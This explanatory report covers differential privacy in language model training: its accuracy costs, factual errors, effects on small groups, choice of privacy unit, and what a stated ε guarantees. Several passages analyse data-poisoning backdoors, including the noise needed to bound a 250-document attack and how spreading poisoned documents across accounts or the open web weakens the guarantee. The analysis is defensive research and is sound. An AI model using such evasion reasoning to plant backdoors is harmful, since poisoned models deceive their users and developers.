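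Developers sometimes keep accuracy high by accepting a weak guarantee. Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy*, fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter code completion model on internal code from the software company JetBrains. On a measure of overlap with the correct code, the model scored 69.3 before fine-tuning, 75.3 after ordinary fine-tuning and 74.8 after private fine-tuning. Private fine-tuning kept 92% of the improvement on this measure, but only about 70% when another language model judged the results. However, ε was about 30, which lets the probability of an outcome change by a factor of about 10¹³. The researchers also tried ε = 4 and judged that 30 gave the better trade-off.

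Membership inference was much less successful against the private model, scoring 0.61 compared with 0.90 for the ordinary model, where 0.5 is guessing. But the private model was trained on only 80,000 examples, while the ordinary one was trained on 8 million. Without an ordinary model trained on the same 80,000 examples, nobody can tell how much of the change in accuracy or leakage came from differential privacy.

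The choice of public pretraining data also affects how well a privately trained model performs. In *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026), a better mixture of 16 public text sources lowered a model's perplexity (its uncertainty about the next token) on Enron emails by about 13% after private fine-tuning at ε = 1. Pretraining can help less when the private data differs from the public data. Xu and Chen pretrained ResNet-18 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and fine-tuned it privately at ε = 3 on rotated ones. Accuracy was 91% without rotation, 66% at 22.5 degrees and 37% at 67.5 degrees. They do not report results for non-private fine-tuning on the rotated images, so privacy may account for only part of the drop. A hospital that privately fine-tunes a general model on unusual medical records could still lose more accuracy than it would expect from tests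 on familiar data.

### Factual errors

Private models also make more factual errors when they write freely, a cost that perplexity and multiple-choice tests can miss. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, on 355 Wikipedia articles about AI and science written after its original training data ended, mixed with 20,000 randomly chosen articles. They then had it write articles from the 355 titles and scored them by the share of claims that the real articles supported, as they had done for VaultGemma.

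| Model | Articles on AI | Articles on science |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Ordinary fine-tuning had improved the scores by only four or five points, and private fine-tuning at ε = 8 lost all of that improvement on AI topics and most of it on science. Human reviewers found a larger difference. Among the better articles, they judged that the source supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the private model's at ε = 16. The private model often had lower perplexity than the ordinary one on the same topics, so a developer who checked only perplexity could have concluded that it was the better model.

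Ramesh and colleagues suggest that noise flattens the model's predictions. In their tests, private models spread their probability over more possible next tokens, including wrong ones. When the models had failed to learn a fact, they often wrote something false instead of leaving it out. Private fine-tuning left knowledge from pretraining largely intact, so it mainly affects how well models learn new facts.

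Rare facts are the hardest to learn. In an experiment with invented facts, GPT-2 trained without noise could learn a fact that appeared once in each of 15 passes over the data. At ε = 30, the fact had to appear 60 times in each pass. Private pretraining had a similar effect on facts. VaultGemma's articles on AI and science scored 9 to 11 points lower than Gemma 3 1B's.

### Small groups and unusual records

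The same arithmetic explains why small groups of people may lose more accuracy. In a batch of 1,000 records with a noise multiplier of 1, the noise in any one direction is typically one clipping length. A pattern shared by 500 records can push the model by up to 500 clipping lengths, but a pattern found in a single record can push it by at most one, so the noise easily hides it.

In Xu and Chen's theory, the part of a group's error bound that comes from noise is inversely proportional to the group's share of the data. That part is therefore ten times as large for a group with 2% of the records as for an otherwise similar group with 20%. The bound also rises if the group's distinguishing features are weak, or if its gradients are long, because clipping removes more of a long gradient. In their experiments on artificial data, the gaps between groups widened as noise increased.

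Private training can also reduce accuracy on unusual members of a large group. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ranked the test images by how much they added to the variety within their class. Ordinary models were almost equally accurate on typical and unusual images, but private models at ε = 8 were clearly less accurate on the unusual ones. They argue that this happens because a network recognizes typical images by features common to the class but has to memorize details to recognize unusual ones, and both clipping and noise interfere with memorization. They used a single learning rate and clipping limit, so better settings might have narrowed the gap.

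This drawback is hard to separate from the protection, because DP-SGD limits the influence of an unusual record in the same way whether it is a poisoned sentence or a genuine but badly handwritten seven. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) presents a method meant to reduce the harm to small and easily confused groups. Some private training methods adjust the clipping limit during training, and this one keeps the limit from falling so low that it removes most of those groups' contribution. However, a higher limit would also give a poisoned record more influence on the model.

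Private training makes outcomes less equal in some cases but not others. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) found that strong privacy put minorities at a disadvantage when separate models generated artificial data for each group, but had no visible effect with a simpler generator. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) found that private language models showed less stereotyping in the likelihoods they gave to sentences, but this improvement did not carry over consistently to the text they wrote or their answers to questions.

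### The price of a guarantee against poisoning

A guarantee that covers hundreds of poisoned records would sacrifice more accuracy or require more compute than any of the guarantees above. Suppose a developer wants to ensure that changing 250 records makes no outcome more than e times (about 2.7 times) as likely, apart from a small δ. Group privacy then requires 250ε = 1, so ε must be 0.004, which is 500 times smaller than VaultGemma's. The lowest ε that McKenna and colleagues studied was 1, and no published language model appears to have been trained with an ε near 0.004, so nobody knows how useful one would be.

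The required noise can be calculated, however. The noise multiplier would have to be about 16 instead of 0.61, given VaultGemma's batch size, number of steps and δ, and assuming that training used the full dataset. The noise vector would be about as long as the longest possible average gradient. A larger batch alone would not help, because the noise-to-batch ratio would already be at its minimum for that amount of data. Google would need about 25 times as much data (330 trillion tokens) and a batch 25 times as large to restore VaultGemma's ratio.

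The alternative is to accept a worse model, and the scaling laws roughly indicate how small it would be. Training on VaultGemma's 12.7 billion sequences at ε = 0.004 would be about as noisy as training on 54 million records at ε = 1. For datasets about that size, McKenna and colleagues predict that the best model has between 17 million and 130 million parameters, far fewer than VaultGemma's 1 billion. This extrapolates results for BERT well beyond the range they were fitted to, so the only reliable conclusion is that the best model would be smaller.

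But few defenders need to keep the probability of every outcome from changing by more than a factor of e. A developer might be satisfied if an attack that would succeed by chance once in a million runs could succeed at most 1% of the time. Under the Gaussian formula for groups, that goal requires much less noise. The table uses the same assumptions about VaultGemma's training and includes 660 sequences, the number in which 250 documents of the length used by Souly and colleagues would probably appear.

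| Goal | Noise multiplier | Compared with VaultGemma |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1% success with 250 poisoned sequences | 1.5 | 2.4 times |
| At most 1% success with 660 poisoned sequences | 3.6 | 5.8 times |
| No outcome more than e times as likely with 250 | 16 | 25 times |

A guarantee against the 250-document attack might therefore take about six times VaultGemma's noise. Google would need about six times as much data and computing to fully offset the extra noise, which is a lot for a model that already trails GPT-2 on several tests. The attacker could also respond by publishing more documents, which would raise the required noise roughly in proportion.

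As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have announced a frontier model pretrained with differential privacy. Google's recent public work has moved toward fine-tuning. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, McKenna and colleagues, June 2026) presents the software behind VaultGemma as a way for companies to fine-tune models on their own data while protecting that data from extraction.

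## What the guarantee covers in a language model

Differential privacy suits a table in which each row holds only one person's data. Text rarely has this structure, so some researchers argue that a guarantee for single records means little in a language model. Others object to calling a model private when only part of its training was private. Both groups accept the mathematics but question what the guarantee applies to.

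### Secrets that many people repeat

*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee et al., 2022) argues that private information in text has no clear borders. In its example, Alice texts Bob about her divorce, Bob asks about custody of the children, and Bob later tells Charlie. Deleting Alice's messages leaves the news in Bob's replies, and deleting their whole conversation still leaves it in Bob's conversation with Charlie. Even a guarantee for everything Alice wrote would not cover her secret, because Bob wrote about it too.

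A text can contain a secret about someone who wrote none of it. In the Enron emails, Brown and colleagues found that an employee had sent their wife's Social Security number to a colleague to arrange insurance. Differential privacy guarantees contributors that adding their own text changes the model little, and Brown and colleagues accept that this holds however the records are related. But the guarantee does not extend to the people the text describes. They are the same people as the contributors only for data such as a search history, which one person writes alone.

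If 20 sequences contain the same phone number and training has ε = 2 for each sequence, group privacy gives an ε of 40 for the 20 together. This lets the probability of an outcome grow by a factor of up to about 2 × 10¹⁷. The chance of guessing a random ten-digit number is one in ten billion, and multiplying it by that factor gives a bound above 1, so the guarantee no longer limits extraction.

The actual risk may be much smaller. By the same rough calculation as for the poisoned sequences, 20 sequences would have pushed VaultGemma by about 80 clipping lengths over all of training, while the accumulated noise was typically about 190. A number repeated 20 times might therefore stay hidden in practice. Brown and colleagues concede that real leakage is often below the proven limit, and that training with differential privacy is better for users than training without it. But the main advantage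 of differential privacy over less formal methods is its proof, which is too weak to help with widely repeated secrets.

No number of repetitions reliably separates public facts from private ones. Most widely repeated facts on the web are public, but Brown and colleagues give counterexamples. A company's credit card number may circulate among hundreds of employees, and more than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of offshore financial records, for over a year before publishing anything.

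*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to generating private synthetic data, takes the more pragmatic view that if several relatives each mention one family member's illness, group privacy still offers some protection as long as only about five people's data contain it. The amount of protection depends on how easily someone could already guess the illness. If ε = 1 for each person, then ε = 5 for a group of five, which means their data can multiply an attacker's chance of guessing correctly by at most about 148. If that chance was one in 10,000, it can rise to at most 1.5%. If it was one in 100, the limit is above 100% and so has no effect.

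Brown and colleagues recommend training only on text that its writers intended for the general public, then adapting the model to each user's private text on the user's own device. This would avoid most of the problem, but it requires determining what the writers intended, which may be as hard as determining which parts of a text reveal a secret.

### Sequences, documents and people

A developer can choose a larger privacy unit so that more of the repetition falls inside one record. Sequences are the easiest unit because the developer does not need to know who wrote the text. A document-level unit keeps the parts of an article together, but copies on other websites still count as separate records. A person-level guarantee covers everything one person contributed.

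The choice matters a lot for medical records because clinicians often copy text from a patient's previous note into the next one, so the same details recur for years. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) further trained Qwen3.5-9B on 378,035 notes from 26,948 patients. They then gave the model a patient's name, date of birth, latest visit date, provider and clinic, and had it write a note. In 95.9% of cases, the output contained at least 30 consecutive tokens from that patient's real notes, and it drew on 2.81 different notes on average. The outputs also revealed diagnoses. Using them to distinguish patients whose records mentioned an abortion from those whose records did not gave a score of 0.91, where guessing would score 0.5.

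Some of this copying was harmless, since 36% of the matching tokens were standard template text. An attacker who knew only public facts, such as age and occupation, got almost no copied text and did no better than chance at identifying diagnoses. But the more successful prompts used details that appear in an ordinary appointment reminder.

Ronaghi and colleagues did not test private training, but their figures can be used to compare privacy units. The average patient had 14 notes totaling about 37,000 tokens, or 36 sequences of 1,024 tokens. A guarantee of ε = 2 per sequence would give the patient's whole record an ε of about 72, and ε = 2 per note would give it 28. Only a per-patient guarantee would keep it at 2. Hospitals can use this unit because they know which notes belong to which patient, and it covers all text copied within a patient's file.

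*Mind the Privacy Unit!* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests two ways to fine-tune a language model with person-level privacy. The first keeps at most k records from each person and adds enough noise to protect any k records together. The second changes DP-SGD so that each step draws a batch of people, averages the gradients of several records from each person, and clips each person's average. The clipping puts the same limit on each person's influence on a step, however many records they have.

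They fine-tuned GPT-2 small on Enron emails, treating each sender as one person. The median sender had 2 emails in the training data, the average was 13.2, and one sender had 5,049. The table shows perplexity (lower is better) with the first method.

| Emails kept per sender | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35.7 | 32.0 | 30.1 | 23.0 |
| 5 | 34.3 | 30.9 | 28.7 | 19.9 |
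| 10 | 35.2 | 31.5 | 28.5 | 19.5 |

Without privacy, keeping more emails per sender always helped. At ε = 1, keeping ten was worse than keeping five because the extra noise outweighed the benefit of the extra text. Person-level privacy substantially reduced the model's quality here even at ε = 8, partly because the dataset had only about 18,000 senders to hide each person among.

Charles and colleagues (2025) also compared the two approaches. According to a summary in *Differential Privacy Regularization* (2024), sampling whole people tends to give better privacy and better models for the same amount of computing, especially when the guarantee is strict or the computing budget is large. But smaller units are still common. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) protects single prompts, so a person who contributed 50 prompts gets only group privacy for 50 records.

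Person-level privacy also requires knowing who contributed what. *How to DP-fy Your Data* points out that accounts are an imperfect substitute for people. Someone with two accounts may have an ε of 2 when the developer promised 1, a modest loss of privacy. Nobody has a reliable list of who wrote the text collected from the web, so developers can't offer a person-level guarantee for pretraining on it.

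A phone keyboard is a much easier case. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's new system for training its keyboard models. The unit is a device. Phones upload encrypted training data, and only approved programs running in protected hardware can decrypt it. A public log lists these programs, so outsiders can check that they add the promised noise. This addresses the risk of a dishonest server, although the hardware has known security weaknesses.

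Because the server collects the data before training starts, it can spread each device's contributions evenly. For one English model with 11.8 million uploads, no device took part in more than 3 of 5,000 rounds, compared with 8 under the previous system. In a live test, a model trained with about a third of the old privacy budget (on a scale explained below) left typing speed almost unchanged. But the largest models trained this way have 10 million parameters, a hundredth of VaultGemma's size. The device-level guarantee does not solve Alice's problem either, because Bob's messages about Alice are on Bob's phone.

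### Private fine-tuning of public models

Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, object to calling a model private when only its fine-tuning was differentially private. They imagine a company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on customers' messages with an ε of 0.1 and advertises the model as privacy-preserving. A customer, Peter W., types "The phone number of Peter W. is", and the model supplies the right number and an address. The company can truthfully reply that its fine-tuning did not leak the number, which GPT-2 had learned from the web. The company is fictional, but GPT-2 did memorize the contact details of a real Peter W., who had posted them with some technical documents.

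GPT-2's pretraining data included a transcript of several thousand chat messages about sensitive political topics, and the people who wrote them probably did not know that anyone had recorded the chat. Differentially private fine-tuning does not protect such text, and further training may even make it easier to extract. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao et al., 2025) describes an attack in which targeted fine-tuning made a model leak more of what it had memorized in pretraining.

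Defenders reply that public pretraining makes useful private models possible. Tramèr and colleagues themselves cite evidence for this from ImageNet, where the best image classifier trained privately from scratch reached 39.4% accuracy at ε = 8. A model first trained on four billion web images reached 86.8% at ε = 1, about as good as the best non-private model trained on ImageNet alone. For language models, *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) reports only modest losses from private fine-tuning.

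These results may exaggerate how well the approach would work on sensitive data. Tramèr and colleagues note that every type of object in CIFAR-10 also appears in ImageNet, so a model pretrained on ImageNet has little left to learn from the "private" images. (Some of the backdoor experiments on private image classifiers used this same pair of datasets.) CLIP labels 96.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly without having seen any of CIFAR-10's training images, which amounts to perfect privacy for that dataset. Later work on chest X-rays, a more realistic test, came close to the best non-private accuracy after public pretraining. However, it did not include models trained privately from scratch, so it does not show how much the pretraining helped.

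The defenders' reply does not answer the complaint about the word "private", because public pretraining can be useful and still be misleadingly described. A developer can meet that complaint by stating that the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. But protecting people like Peter W. requires either private pretraining, with the loss of accuracy seen in VaultGemma, or pretraining on text that contains little personal information. Tramèr and colleagues suggest carefully curated sources such as Wikipedia, but consider it an open question whether these would be enough to train a good model.

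### How to read a stated ε

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its final advice on such claims in March 2025 as *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais et al., 2025). NIST depicts the approach as a pyramid, with ε at the top and the exposure of data during collection at the base, and advises evaluators to examine every level. For a language model, evaluators would need to know δ, the privacy unit, which training stages the guarantee covers, how often the same text or person can appear in different units, and who can see the raw data.

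The guidelines are only advice, and official attitudes to differential privacy vary. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce, which includes NIST, banned the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from adding noise to their statistics. Desfontaines argues in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that future releases will be either much less useful or unsafe.

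Similar values of ε can describe very different guarantees. Desfontaines' list of real deployments includes Google's Environmental Insights Explorer, which publishes statistics about how people travel.

| Product | Stated guarantee | Privacy unit | What adds to the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma | ε ≤ 2 | One sequence of 1,024 tokens | Other sequences with the same information |
| Environmental Insights Explorer | ε = 2 | One user's data for one week | The same user's other weeks |
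| Google keyboard, English | zCDP of 0.215, or ε ≈ 4.7 | One device | The same person's other devices |

Adding the weekly values gives a year of travel data an ε of 104. The keyboard has the largest ε in the table, but its unit covers everything a device contributed to training. Its budget is stated in another measure, zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), and a standard conversion at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ gives the ε of 4.7. The same conversion gives ε ≈ 8.3 for the previous keyboard model, which had a zCDP of 0.641. The new budget is about a third of the old one in zCDP, but more than half in ε.

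A random secret is so hard to guess that an ε of 8 or more can still limit extraction, even though it does not prevent membership inference. But this protection disappears quickly if the secret appears in several records. The table shows the largest number of records that can contain a secret while the proven upper bound on the probability of guessing the secret in one try stays at or below 1%, assuming δ is negligible.

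| Secret | Blind chance | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis that one person in 1,000 has | 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A random six-digit code | 1 in a million | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| A random ten-digit phone number | 1 in 10 billion | 18 | 9 | 2 |
| A random 16-digit number | 1 in 10¹⁶ | 32 | 16 | 4 |

At ε = 8, a six-digit code has useful protection only if it appears in a single record, and the diagnosis isn't usefully protected even then. A developer who relies on a large ε to prevent extraction therefore needs to remove repeated text or choose a privacy unit that contains all the copies. *How to DP-fy Your Data* also recommends audits that go beyond the formal privacy unit, such as measuring leakage for a person who contributed ten examples when the guarantee covers only one.

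### Prompts, retrieved documents and repeated lessons

A model can repeat anything in its input, no matter how private its training was. If an assistant retrieves a patient's file to answer a question, a guarantee for the training data doesn't limit what the assistant reveals from that file. The same is true of a user's prompts and of stored conversations. Mireshghallah and Li (2025) mention in *Position* that public links exposed more than 370,000 conversations with the chatbot Grok. They also had ChatGPT's research tool look up the name of someone's pet cat, a common answer to password-recovery questions, and it found the name in a comment hidden in a web page's code.

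Mireshghallah and Li reviewed 1,322 papers on AI privacy from 2016 to 2025 and found that 92% dealt with memorized training data or with cryptographic protection for chats. Less than 8% dealt with leaks through AI agents, with guessing personal traits from harmless-looking text, or with collecting scattered public facts about someone. They conclude that researchers neglect the most pressing risks. Their count measures research effort but not how much harm each kind of leak causes.

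Developers can also apply differential privacy when a model is in use, but this takes a separate mechanism with its own privacy budget. *Profile-DP* (2026), for example, protects the personal profile that a user shares with an assistant. It randomizes every fact in the profile except those the user has agreed to share. Randomizing would not work for a retrieved list of medications, which must be accurate, so protecting such documents depends on controlling who can access them.

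A training guarantee also does not prevent a model from learning harmful behavior from many records. Private training is supposed to preserve patterns that many records share, and the definition does not distinguish a backdoor from a grammatical rule. The protection also depends on the unit of the guarantee. Suppose one person contributes 250 poisoned documents to a fine-tuning dataset. A sequence-level guarantee treats them as more than 400 records and provides no useful limit, while a person-level guarantee treats them as one. With the person-level guarantee, at ε = 2 and negligible δ, an attack that would succeed by chance once in a million runs can succeed at most about seven times in a million.

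This works only if the developer knows that the documents came from the same person. An attacker who spreads them over 250 accounts is limited only by the much weaker group bound, and an attacker who publishes on the open web doesn't need an account with the developer.
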